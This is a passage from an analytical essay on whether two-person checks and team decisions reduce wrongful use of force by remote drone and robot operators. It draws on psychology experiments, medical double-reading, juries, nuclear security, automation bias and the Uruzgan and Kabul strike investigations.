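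In *The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off*, the psychologists Waytz and Young found that the more people think of a group as having a mind of its own, the less they think of its members as having individual minds. Medical Xpress (2011) reports that people held members of such cohesive groups responsible for what the group did together, but not individually responsible for acts on the group's behalf. If the public thinks of a drone team as a unit, it might therefore blame everyone in the team and still pay little attention to who approved the shot.

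The participants in these experiments only judged other people, so the results don't show how team members themselves would behave. Team members might take less care if they expected lighter punishment.

### Killing from another room

Rutchick and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of distance in *Technologically Facilitated Remoteness Increases Killing Behavior*. Volunteers were asked to kill ladybirds with a machine, either in the same room or remotely through a video link. Those who worked remotely killed more. This supports the worry that people use force more readily from a distance, but people often kill insects without much thought, and ladybirds pose no threat. The experiment also did not test shared decisions.

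In the mouse experiment, everyone decided at a computer and left the killing to someone else, so even the people who chose alone were at a distance. Together, the two experiments suggest that distance and shared decisions can each increase harm, but they don't show what happens when the two are combined. Remote operators might already feel so detached that adding a colleague makes little difference. Or a colleague might matter more at a distance, because what operators see on the screen isn't vivid enough to keep them from excusing themselves on the grounds that someone else decided.

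Researchers could test how sharing a decision and making it remotely affect felt responsibility by having some people decide alone and others in pairs, with half of each group at the scene and half watching by video. The pairs would need to use the same decision rule in both settings. Otherwise, a difference in how much influence each person has over the decision could be mistaken for an effect of distance.

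### From volunteers to trained operators

Taking €10 to let a mouse die is selfish, but an officer who fires may be saving someone's life. The experiments are therefore most relevant when the officer has reason to doubt that the person on the screen is dangerous. Officers also have motives other than money. They may want to end a long siege, protect a colleague or satisfy a commander, and feeling that a refusal would change nothing could make it easier to give in to any of these motives.

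A formal right to refuse may not prevent this. A drone pilot who knows that another pilot will take his seat and fire is in much the same position as a student who expects someone else in the group to kill the mice. A two-person rule protects people best if a refusal stops the shot until somebody has reconsidered the reasons for it.

Trained operators would also have more experience than most volunteers. In the charity experiment, repeating the task once made people in groups more selfish, probably because they learned that their restraint had been wasted. A supervisor who has seen her refusals stop bad shots would learn that her restraint had an effect, but one whose superiors always overrule her might soon approve everything.

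Members of a team can also fail by saying nothing. Fischer and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined results from more than 7,700 people and found that individuals were generally less likely to help when others were present. The effect was smaller in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because people recognised the need for help more quickly. This is mildly encouraging for a team watching a shooting, but less so for an analyst with a vague doubt about a quiet man on a screen, because the scene does not look like an emergency and several colleagues could raise the same doubt.

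Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) studied soldiers in *The Effect of Military Training on the Sense of Agency and Outcome Processing*, using a similar task in which participants gave shocks for money, either by choice or on an experimenter's orders. They concluded that working in a strict hierarchy can blur the difference between choosing freely and obeying, but that trained officers had a stronger sense of agency. They compared different people instead of following the same people through training, so the officers may have differed from the start. The conclusion also relies partly on the disputed time estimates. If training is the cause, a sensor operator who has only followed orders may be less ready to object than one who has also practised making the decision.

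## Evidence on whether groups judge better in high-stakes tasks

An operator's willingness to object helps only if his objection is right. In the experiments with shocks and mice, the volunteers believed they knew what their choices would do, so they didn't have to work out what was true. A remote team often has to judge whether an object is a gun, or whether the man on the screen is the one a caller described. Researchers have compared groups with individuals on similar questions in simulators, hospitals and courts, but hardly ever when the use of a weapon depends on the answer.

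### Choosing between two robots

The experiment closest to a drone team's work is reported in *Group Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation* (Nguyen, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025). In each of 100 trials, 100 people steered two simulated robots towards a narrow gap, for six seconds each. The robots looked identical, but one responded to the controls slightly later. Participants then said which robot responded faster and rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

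The researchers excluded 20 people for performing poorly or giving nearly the same confidence rating every time. A computer then paired each of the remaining 80 with all the others, making 3,160 pairs. When a pair disagreed, the computer adopted the answer of the more confident member. These answers were right more often than those of the pair's better member.

The members of these pairs never met. The result shows that two people's answers contain useful information, but two people in a control room might not use it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that differences in status can affect real joint decisions.

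The statistics are also weaker than they look. Each person belongs to 79 pairs, but the tests treat the pairs as independent. Someone who was unusually good at knowing when he was right would improve all 79 of his pairs. The reported probability of getting such a result by chance, less than 1 in 10,000, is therefore too low. For pairs in which both people judged their own confidence well, the paper gives the same probability beside a test value of 1.39, which would normally arise by chance about one time in six, so one of the two figures must be wrong. Another version of the paper, *Joint Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation* (2025), reports the same experiment, so it does not confirm the result.

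The benefit shrank as the two members' success rates diverged, and once the gap passed eight percentage points, following the more confident person was less successful than following the person with the higher success rate. The benefit also disappeared when both members were about as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones. The task kept everyone's success rate similar by becoming harder for people who did well and easier for people who struggled, but a veteran drone pilot and a newly appointed supervisor could differ by far more than eight points.

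Nobody suffered if a participant chose the slower robot. Participants had also steered both robots themselves, whereas a supervisor usually only watches the video.

### When pairs can talk

In an earlier study, *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010), the pairs did meet. Each person saw two displays of striped patches, each for less than a tenth of a second, and said which display contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. If the two disagreed, they talked until they agreed on an answer. In the first experiment, the 15 pairs were better at detecting faint differences than their better members were alone.

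The pairs benefited from telling each other how sure they were. Another 14 pairs, who could share only their choices, gained nothing from working together, even though they learned the right answer after every trial. Pairs who could talk but never learned the right answer still benefited. This is encouraging for police teams, who may never find out whether a man they decided not to shoot was dangerous.

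Bahrami and colleagues worked out how well a pair can do if its members share only their confidence. If s₁ and s₂ measure how sensitive each person is to a difference in contrast, the pair's sensitivity is at most:

(s₁ + s₂) / √2

Two equally sensitive people can therefore be about 1.41 times as sensitive together as either is alone. But if one is only 0.3 times as sensitive as the other, the pair reaches 1.3 / 1.41, or 0.92 times the better person's sensitivity, and that person should decide alone. The pair and the better person break even at a ratio of about 0.41. Below that ratio, the weaker person adds as much random error to the joint decision as the stronger one does, but too little information to make up for it.

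To test this, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one member's display. The pairs then did no better than their better member, and most pairs with very unequal sensitivity did worse than that member. A police team could face the same problem if an officer sees the suspect directly while a supervisor sees a compressed video. Both may be unaware of how much detail the video has lost.

Pairs also keep relying on confidence when it points to the wrong answer, and then do worse than one person alone, according to *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*. This could happen with the phone that looks like a gun on dim video.

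Pairs may not need to talk to judge well. *Does interaction matter?* (Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues, 2014) tested whether they could follow the more confident person instead. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary, this rule can be just as accurate as talking, especially when the two people are about equally reliable. An armed team could collect confidence ratings in a second or two, with a button for each person. But it should not let the more confident person decide to fire, because a supervisor with a doubt could then no longer veto an officer who felt certain.

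Working in a pair may even make each person's own judgement worse. In *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface* (Valeriani, Cinel and Poli, 2017), people searched realistic pictures for a target. People working alone were wrong in about 19% of cases in one experiment and 23% in another. Members of pairs who would be able to communicate were wrong in 34% of cases on their first response, before communicating. They may have expected their partner to correct them, or been distracted by preparing to communicate. If wrongful force followed the same pattern and the two people's errors had a correlation of 0.5, two people who both had to consent would err about 22.5% of the time, hardly better than one person alone.

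### Dividing the work between operators

A second person can also take over part of the job. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, 2010) compared 16 people working alone with 16 pairs in a simulated search for explosives. In the harder version, lone operators found an average of 28 of about 65 hidden mines in 20 minutes, and pairs found 30.5. The improvement was small partly because the remaining mines were hard to find.

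The pairs did have more attention to spare. Each member answered 42% more of a commander's questions than people working alone did, and felt less time pressure. In an armed team, that spare attention might allow somebody to notice a bystander.

The pairs that found the most mines tended to specialise, with one member running most of the minesweeping robots. Specialising makes sense in a search, but two people who do different jobs do not check each other's judgement. A drone pilot who leaves all identification to an analyst has more time to fly but no longer provides a second opinion about the target.

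Operators could also send the same robot conflicting commands, and it followed the latest one. This did little harm in a simulated minefield. If the robot were armed, an order to shoot could override an order to hold fire simply because it came half a second later. A team that lets several people control one robot needs a rule that a command to stop always overrides other commands.

### Second readers of mammograms

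Medicine offers better evidence about high-stakes judgements. In England, two readers examine each mammogram, an X-ray used to look for breast cancer. If they disagree about whether the woman needs more tests, many screening centres ask a third reader or a panel to decide, a step called arbitration.

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, analysed a year of results for 805,206 women at centres that used arbitration. The first readers wanted to recall 4.76% of the women for more tests. One or both readers wanted to recall 6.19%, but arbitration reduced this to 4.08%. The second reader alone spotted 627 of the 7,055 cancers found.

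Double reading therefore found more cancers while recalling fewer women. Requiring two people's consent usually reduces false alarms but misses more threats. Arbitration avoided this because disputed cases got another look. Similarly, if a police officer and a supervisor disagree during a siege about what a man is holding, they could move the drone to get a better angle and ask someone who has not heard the argument.

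The comparison may overstate the benefit of a second reader. First readers knew that a colleague would look at the same images, so they may have taken less care. The cancers that only second readers found were also more often at a very early stage, and some of these might never have caused harm. Even so, this is the strongest evidence that a second judgement can reduce both kinds of error in work with serious consequences.

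The conditions were unusually good for accurate judgment. English readers examine thousands of mammograms a year, later tests show whether many of their suspicions were right, and they don't have to decide within seconds. Operators of an armed robot would get far less practice.

### Checking an answer somebody has already given

Many second checks are less independent than they appear. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2022) reported that the first reader's verdict influenced second readers in England when they could see it. This partly undoes the advantage of having two readers.

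Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a child. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at an Australian children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses nearly always complied, but in 92.5% of cases the first nurse gave the second information that could influence the check, such as the dose she had worked out. Only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent.

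The researchers found no clear link between compulsory double-checks and fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 35% lower to 21% higher. When nurses chose to double-check, the odds were 29% lower. Those nurses may have been more careful in general, but a check that a nurse asks for because she is unsure may also get more attention than one that happens dozens of times a day.

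*A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (Douglass, Elder and colleagues, 2018) provides stronger support for double-checking. The researchers planted mistakes in simulated emergencies for 43 pairs of nurses. A nurse checking alone noticed the wrong vial 54% of the time, while two nurses always noticed it. When the dose was wrong for the patient's weight, one nurse noticed 9% of the time and two nurses 33%, though with so few pairs this difference could be due to chance. Two people can therefore catch errors that one misses, but two-thirds of the pairs still missed the wrong dose, which was harder to spot because they had to redo the calculation instead of reading a label.

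Experts with plenty of time can also copy each other. After the Madrid train bombings in 2004, an FBI examiner wrongly matched a fingerprint on a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two more FBI examiners confirmed the match, and an expert appointed by the court later agreed. Mayfield spent two weeks in detention before Spanish police identified the print as another man's. The Justice Department's Inspector General reported in 2006 that the two confirming FBI examiners had known the first examiner's conclusion before they began. The prints were very similar, so independent examiners might have made the same mistake, but each confirmation was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

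The ION lock-out would have had this weakness if the supervisor heard the officer's opinion first. The supervisor could easily enter what she sees on the video before she receives the officer's request, which need not take any longer if she is already watching. The lock could then open only if her description agreed with the officer's.

### Juries, judges and group polarisation

Juries have much more time than armed teams, and they decide questions that are nearly as serious. Their accuracy is hard to measure because usually nobody knows for certain whether a defendant was guilty. *The American Jury* (Kalven and Zeisel, 1966) compared jury verdicts in some 3,500 criminal trials with how the judges said they would have decided, and the two agreed in roughly three-quarters of the trials. That does not show how often either was right, since judge and jury could both be wrong in the same case.

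Kalven and Zeisel also found that the side with a majority on the first ballot won about nine times in ten. Most verdicts therefore seem to be decided before the jurors start to argue. If that holds for an armed team, getting each member to look carefully at the video may matter more than giving the team longer to talk.

Discussion can push a group that already leans one way further in that direction, an effect called group polarisation. Members hear more arguments for the side most of them favour, and some want to show that they share the group's values at least as strongly as anyone else. Myers and Kaplan found this effect in simulated juries in 1976. Discussion made people surer that the defendant was guilty when the evidence suggested guilt, and more lenient when the evidence was weak.

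Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating about Dollars*, studied more than 500 mock juries with about 3,000 members. The members decided first alone and then together how severely to punish companies that had injured people. Discussion made punishment ratings more severe in serious cases and milder in minor ones, but generally raised the sums of money awarded. In 27% of the juries, the award was at least as high as the highest that any member had favoured beforehand.

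Polarisation can make a team either more or less willing to use force. A team that at first suspects a false alarm may talk itself into waiting too long. But a team that launches a drone because somebody reported a gunman probably expects from the start to find one. After five people agree that a blurred shape looks like a rifle, each may be more certain than before, even though nobody has learned anything new about it.

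Groups may judge better when one member holds different views. American federal appeals usually go to panels of three judges. Sunstein, Schkade and colleagues found in *Are Judges Political?* (2006) that in many areas of law, judges voted most predictably along party lines when both colleagues were appointees of their own party. Cross and Tiller (1998) reported that panels were more likely to follow precedent that conflicted with the majority's politics when one member was from the other party. That judge could not outvote the others but could threaten to expose their departure from precedent in a written dissent.

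For a drone team, the equivalent of mixing political parties might be including a crisis counsellor or negotiator whose job gives her a different view of what the man on the screen is doing. She would need the standing to object, and because drone teams don't publish dissents, the team would need to record her objection where a reviewer could find it.

### Extra guards and nuclear security

Adding people can make a system less safe even if each does some useful checking. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after the September 11 attacks had led to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites. Extra guards are usually expected to help because if one fails, another may succeed, but Sagan gave three reasons why this can go wrong.

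Any additional guard may turn out to be a traitor. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards assassinated her in 1984, and someone guarding nuclear material could help to steal it. As an invented example, suppose each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to help a thief. The chance that at least one is willing is about 0.5% with five guards and about 2% with 20. If one traitor can do great damage, the extra guards could add more danger than they remove.

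Whether this applies to an armed robot depends on the decision rule. If any one of several supervisors can unlock the weapon, each additional supervisor is another person who might misuse it or have their password stolen. If every supervisor must consent, a new supervisor cannot make the robot fire without the others' agreement.

Sagan's next reason was that guards may do less because they assume others are alert. In August 2007, for example, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several crews should have checked the missiles before takeoff. A member of the aircrew made the last check but looked only at the missiles under one wing, none of which carried a nuclear warhead. Nobody noticed the error for about 36 hours.

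Sagan also warned that people who feel protected may take more risks. This could happen in a police department even if its supervisors are conscientious. Suppose a supervisor's lock halves the rate of wrongful force per incident, and the department's leaders, reassured by it, send armed drones to three times as many incidents. The total amount of wrongful force then rises by half. An experiment that measures only how accurately pairs judge videos could not detect this effect, because the experimenter decides how many videos they see.

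Sagan argued from history and organisational theory, so his cases show that extra protection can backfire but not how often it does. The mammogram results show that extra protection sometimes works well. His argument still gives anyone who approves such a system a reason to track how often the police deploy the robot, as well as how often deployments go wrong.

### Several people with the same computer advice

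One of the checkers in a shared decision may be a computer. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. If software draws a red box round a phone and labels it a weapon, an officer and a supervisor looking at the same box may both be misled by it.

Two people monitoring such a system do not necessarily correct its errors. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) compared pairs with people working alone on a simulated flight task, using a fallible computer aid like the one in the accountability experiment. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. The study included 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, all of whom knew that their instruments, unlike the aid, were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave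 six wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no clear difference to either number.

The co-pilots in this experiment also had to solve multiplication problems, and only the pilots could press the buttons. A supervisor with no other task might catch more mistakes, but supervisors in real control rooms are often busy too and may get an officer's request while handling another incident.

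Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction from the aid had no effect, and neither did training people to check every instruction. Training that explained how people come to rely too much on such aids helped a little, reducing the number of wrong instructions they obeyed from 3.84 to 2.59 of the six. This suggests that if a lock only requires a supervisor to confirm that a suspect is armed, she might press the button as automatically as the students obeyed the aid.

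In another of Skitka's experiments, students with the aid missed on average 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility tended to make more errors, but this correlation does not show whether the feeling or the careless monitoring came first.

Professional pilots make similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that 75% of crews whose equipment automatically sensed problems shut down an engine after a false alert, compared with 25% of crews with paper checklists. This shows that the advice crews received could greatly affect their decisions, even with a colleague in the next seat. The comparison included only crews, so it does not show whether a lone pilot would have done worse.

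Radiologists can also follow bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The radiologists worked alone, but a second radiologist given the same suggestion would have been vulnerable to error on the same images.

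Groups may rely on an AI model's advice even more than individuals do. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023), people predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with help from an AI model. Groups followed the model more than individuals did, whether or not it was right. When groups overruled a wrong recommendation, they were more confident in that decision than individuals were. In a 2024 follow-up, the researchers found that a chatbot assigned to argue against the model's recommendation could help groups rely on the model more sensibly. The volunteers were not trained officers and had no suspect in front of them.

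Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, offer a way to measure how much a person contributes to a decision made with a computer's help. Their measure compares how unpredictable her choices are once the computer's advice is known with how unpredictable they are overall:

her share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is her choice, Y is the advice, and H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Her share is 1 if she ignores the advice and 0 if she always follows it. If the software labels half of all suspects armed, an operator who rejects one in ten labels of each kind has a share of about 0.47. If she rejects one in a hundred, her share is 0.08. Two operators who always accept the label both have a share of 0, so the team's judgement is just the software's label.

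A larger share is not always better, because an operator who pressed buttons at random would have a share of 1. In Douer and Meyer's experiments, participants relied too little on the computer when it was better at the task than they were. The measure also does not assess moral responsibility, since an operator with a share of 0 may still deserve blame.

AI advice can also help as a second opinion if the AI makes different mistakes from the people who use it. A Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women used AI to decide which mammograms needed two readers and to mark suspicious areas. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported in 2025 that this approach found 29% more cancers than ordinary double reading and reduced radiologists' reading by 44%. One person and a good program can therefore outperform two people. Adding a second program may help less, because AI systems often make the same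 mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Even when a human check works, the correction has to reach the people who act. In October 2025, gun-detection software monitoring cameras at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a bag of crisps as a gun. The district's safety staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it. The principal, unaware of the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for help. Officers arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed a 16-year-old boy.

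### Judging within seconds

A second person is most likely to help a remote team if both people have a clear view, judge separately before comparing answers, and look again when they disagree. During a long siege, a police department can arrange all of this. It can also replace a tired observer or bring in someone who has not spent hours hearing that the man inside is about to shoot.

Campus Guardian Angel's pilots would have about 45 seconds, whereas the double-checks in the Australian hospital took 6.4 minutes on average. Arbitration would be impossible in that time, and the pilots could probably exchange only a few words. Whoever first spoke confidently on the radio could easily determine the decision.

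Two people could still judge separately by pressing buttons at the same moment, but the team would need a rule for when they disagree. If any disagreement means holding fire, people in a classroom could die because a supervisor hesitated. Letting the pilot go ahead anyway would mean the supervisor's judgement protects nobody. The safest compromise may be to let one team member with doubts block pepper gel or a collision unless somebody can see the person on the screen attacking, and to rehearse that rule with videos in which the figure running down the corridor is sometimes a teacher.

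## What happened in real teams that use force

A rule that lets anyone with doubts stop a strike works only if people voice their doubts and somebody listens. Rehearsals can't fully test this, because nobody in one has spent a night expecting to kill. Two American strikes in Afghanistan are a harder test. In both, a team watched civilians for hours before killing them, and military investigators later questioned the people involved.

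### Uruzgan, February 2010

On 21 February 2010, three vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians through the mountains of Uruzgan province. They included students returning to university, mechanics buying spare parts and patients with medical appointments. Several miles away, American Special Forces and Afghan soldiers were searching the village of Khod. Their commander came to believe the vehicles held Taliban fighters who meant to attack him, and he cleared two army helicopters to destroy them. According to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), the attack killed up to 23 people and injured 12.

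A Predator drone had followed the vehicles for more than three hours. Much of what the commander believed came from the drone's crew, although they did not carry out the attack. The table below draws on Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, in which the geographer Derek Gregory reconstructs that night from the army's investigation file.

| Group | What they had to go on | Whom they could tell |
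|---|---|---|
| Video analysts in Florida | The drone's video and a digital map | The drone crew and the command post in Kandahar, by typed message |
| Drone crew in Nevada | The video and the analysts' messages | The troops in Khod, by radio |
| Ground commander in Khod | The crew's reports and intercepted radio talk | His superiors, by satellite phone |
| Command post in Kandahar | The video and the ground commander's reports | The ground commander |
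| Helicopter crews | Radio reports, but no video | The troops in Khod, by radio |

At 5.36 in the morning, the analysts reported a child beside one of the vehicles, and two minutes later they reported two children. The crew's sensor operator didn't believe anyone would have children out at that hour. The pilot complained that the analysts were quicker to see children than rifles. He did tell the troops, but he described the children as "possible", a word he later said the crew used when relaying anything they were unsure of.

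About two hours later, the air controller who worked with the ground commander asked whether the children were toddlers or teenagers. The crew answered, without asking the analysts, that they looked like early teens. The analysts then revised their count to a single adolescent, and the controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. The analysts had also wrongly reported that there were no women in the vehicles. They were more careful than the crew, but they were watching the same video, shot from thousands of feet up.

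Their other doubt was about where the vehicles were going. Shortly before seven, two jets flew over and the vehicles turned away from Khod. The air controller wondered whether they were trying to outflank the troops. The lead analyst typed that they seemed to be leaving the area, and then that they were too far away to outflank anyone. A third member of the drone crew, who handled these messages, replied that the jets had probably spooked the drivers. The pilot never passed the analyst's assessment to the troops. He told investigators that treating the vehicles as a threat was the "most conservative call", because it kept the soldiers safe.

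The command post in Kandahar could have corrected the ground commander. The officer on duty overnight had been in the job for three weeks and had little training. He watched the video on a giant screen, made no entry in the log for two hours and woke none of his superiors. "I just monitored and saw what happened," he said afterwards. His replacement noticed that the vehicles were moving away and fetched a military lawyer, but the command post never gave the ground commander an analysis showing that they were not a threat.

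Higher in the chain of command, at Bagram, a colonel's deputy defended the ground commander's plan to wait until the vehicles came within sight. The colonel disagreed, walked out and phoned Kandahar. The officer who took the call thought he wanted a strike, though the colonel said he had also stressed limiting harm to civilians.

The helicopter crews had a different misunderstanding. The ground commander had asked for aircraft as a precaution, but after his request passed through several offices, it described troops already in contact with the enemy, so the crews thought they were rescuing people.

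### How each prediction fares in Uruzgan

When the drone crew discussed how the possible presence of children would affect the rules for a strike, the pilot said he was "not worried from our standpoint so much", but that it was a lot to ask of the ground commander. In Bandura's terms, he was displacing responsibility onto the person with authority, which fits the worry about weakened culpability very well.

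But the crew also looked forward to the attack, and the pilot seemed disappointed that the ground commander would probably not let them fire. Someone that eager might be willing to fire even without a colleague to share the blame. The transcript can't show whether the pilot would have taken the reports of children more seriously if the decision had been his.

People who expect joint decisions to be more careful can point to the analysts, who saw children and correctly judged that the vehicles were leaving. A lone pilot would have had nobody to tell him this. The analysts' commander in Florida had doubled the staff in every position that night so that more people would watch the video. But the extra people could not widen the camera's view, and the analysts could not speak to the man who would decide.

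The crew also overestimated how much agreement they had. When the analysts reported a weapon, the pilot took it to mean they now agreed with him. The analysts were supposed to make such judgements first, but he treated their report as confirmation of his own.

### Whom the investigators blamed

Major General Timothy McHale led the army's investigation. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* reports that a member of his team reviewed the crew's conversations and found 19 passages in which the crew seemed determined to confirm a good target, and 13 in which they altered the analysts' assessments to fit. McHale concluded that a desire to use force had distorted the crew's reports.

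The crew's squadron commander protested that the air controller on the ground had been leaning towards a strike before the crew arrived. Gregory thinks both sides were partly right, because others had begun the story and the crew then adopted and strengthened it.

McHale could criticise the drone crew but could not recommend discipline, because they belonged to the Air Force. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the coalition forces, reprimanded four officers, including senior leaders at battalion and brigade level, and admonished two junior officers. He asked the Air Force to investigate the crew. The US Air Force (2010) said ground and air units shared the fault. The formal punishments therefore reflect who had jurisdiction as much as who contributed most to the deaths.

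The lead analyst's testimony suggests that sharing a decision doesn't make everyone careless. She worked for a contractor, and she told investigators that she had to be completely sure of any assessment because the Air Force could complain to her employer. Her fear of answering for a mistake made her cautious about calling something a weapon, which irritated the crew.

McChrystal ordered more training for command posts and standard terms for describing what people see. The army later warned in its guidance that a word like "flanking" can suggest hostile intent where there is none. These changes are sensible, but the published remedies don't include a direct line between the analysts and the troops, which might have mattered more that morning.

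### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, three days after an attack at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members, a drone strike killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family. Seven of the dead were children. The youngest was two, according to CIVIC (2021), a group that campaigns to protect civilians in war.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that a strike cell in Qatar, a small group that finds targets and directs attacks on them, made a series of assumptions over eight hours. While looking for a car bomb, its members followed Ahmadi's white Toyota and interpreted his errands as preparations for an attack. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved, and found that they had sincerely believed they were stopping a bomber.

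According to KTVZ's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*, Said found that the video showed a child about two minutes before the launch, but the strike cell did not notice. He blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes), but found no violation of the law. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him describing an "aggregate process breakdown" that involved many people. In December 2021 the Defense Department said it would punish nobody.

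This is a clear example of how hard it can be to assign blame within a team, but it is not evidence that anyone in the cell felt less culpable. Said could have found nobody whose conduct was criminal even if all 22 had felt fully responsible.

In *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, the philosophers Talbert and Wolfendale think investigators should ask whether people's conduct showed too little regard for the victims, not only what each person knew and intended. A strike is a collective act, and most of the people involved know only what their own job requires. If investigators consider only knowledge and intent, they will probably find that nobody knew civilians would die and conclude that nobody is responsible. But someone who didn't know a child was there can be blameworthy if a person who cared more would have looked.

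By that standard, the Uruzgan crew are easier to blame than the Kabul cell, because they knew about the report of children and disputed it. In Kabul, blame depends on how hard the child was to see and whether anyone was looking. Said told reporters that the child was easy to miss unless someone was looking for it. That may excuse the person watching the screen, but it raises the question of why nobody had the job of looking for children.

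### A colleague whose job is to disagree

Public accounts of the Kabul strike don't identify anyone in the cell who argued before the launch that Ahmadi was harmless. CNN reported that the CIA had warned of civilians in the area, but only seconds before the missile hit. Said recommended putting people in strike cells to challenge the prevailing interpretation, a practice known as red-teaming. They would point out that seemingly sinister activity could also be innocent, according to Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*.

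Suppose a cell puts the chance that a driver is a bomber at 10%, then sees him load containers into his car. If 80% of bombers and 60% of innocent drivers would do this, the cell should raise its estimate only to about 13%. After five independent observations of the same kind, the estimate should be about 32%. But a cell that asks only whether each action fits a bomber's plan will count five matches and may feel almost certain. A red team would keep asking how often innocent people do the same things.

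In Uruzgan, the analysts were already doing much of a red team's work. Giving them that title would not have helped as long as their objections had to pass through the crew they disagreed with.

Even when team members' doubts are heard, that may not be enough to prevent a strike. In September 2009, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers near Kunduz, and villagers gathered to take the fuel. Geographical Imaginations describes how the pilots of two American jets were reluctant to bomb the crowd and suggested scattering people with a show of force instead. The German commander on the ground, who had the final say, overruled them. Estimates of the number of civilians killed in the bombing range from 60 to more than 140.

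The Intercept's *Attachment 3-2* reproduces a document from the inquiry into a 2018 strike in Somalia. The document states that everyone in the operations centre is "empowered to speak up at any point". That permission is weaker than a veto. It is also weaker than a duty to object, since a junior analyst who is allowed to interrupt a colonel may still decide not to.

An appointed sceptic may also be less effective than a sincere one. In an experiment published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that groups came up with more and better ideas when a member really disagreed than when a member was assigned to play devil's advocate. People may listen politely to a colleague who objects to every strike, then go ahead anyway. Rotating the job among people who also plan strikes might help, since they would know which objections are serious.

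The Pentagon acted on some of these lessons. In 2022 it published a plan to reduce civilian harm, with measures against confirmation bias and the misidentification of targets, and in December 2023 it turned much of the plan into standing policy. But in 2025, after Pete Hegseth became defence secretary, news organisations reported that the Pentagon was moving to close the offices responsible for this work. It is unclear whether any strike cell still had an appointed challenger in 2026, or whether a challenger ever stopped a strike.

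### The strikes that nobody investigates

Both investigations began because civilians had died and other people had found out. Michigan Public (2021) reports that the Pentagon defended the Kabul strike for weeks before calling it a "tragic mistake", and The Intercept (2021) credits journalists in Kabul with contradicting the official account. The army's file on Uruzgan became public only after the American Civil Liberties Union went to court.

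When a colleague's doubt prevents a strike, there are no deaths to investigate, so the case rarely gets reported. The British crew who held fire when the sensor operator glimpsed a passer-by are an exception. The reported cases therefore make doubt look less useful than it is. Suppose 50 planned strikes would each kill civilians by mistake, and doubts stop 45 of them. Investigators look into the other five and find in each that someone had a doubt but it didn't stop the strike. A person who read only those five reports would conclude that doubts never work, when they worked nine times out of ten. An air force that planned only five mistaken strikes, and where doubts never worked, would produce the same five reports.

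Some mistaken strikes also stay hidden, perhaps because no journalist reached the site, and these would make teams look better than they are. Armed forces could resolve much of this uncertainty by counting the strikes they cancel and recording who objected and why. Airlines have long used confidential near-miss reports in this way.

Said himself warned against generalising from what he called a "very unique" strike, carried out in a hurry and under threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that his account raises doubts about methods used throughout the drone programme. Both could be right, since haste may have exposed a weakness in those methods that is usually less dangerous.

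Rates are better evidence than individual disasters, but the available ones are hard to interpret. Larry Lewis, a military analyst (not the law professor who praised extra sets of eyes), studied records from Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011. Geographical Imaginations reports his finding that drones were ten times more likely than conventional strike aircraft to cause civilian casualties when they released weapons. If having more people watching reliably made strikes safer, we would expect drones to be less likely to cause them. But drones and jets may have attacked different kinds of targets, and drones can stay overhead and record casualties that a jet's pilot would not see.

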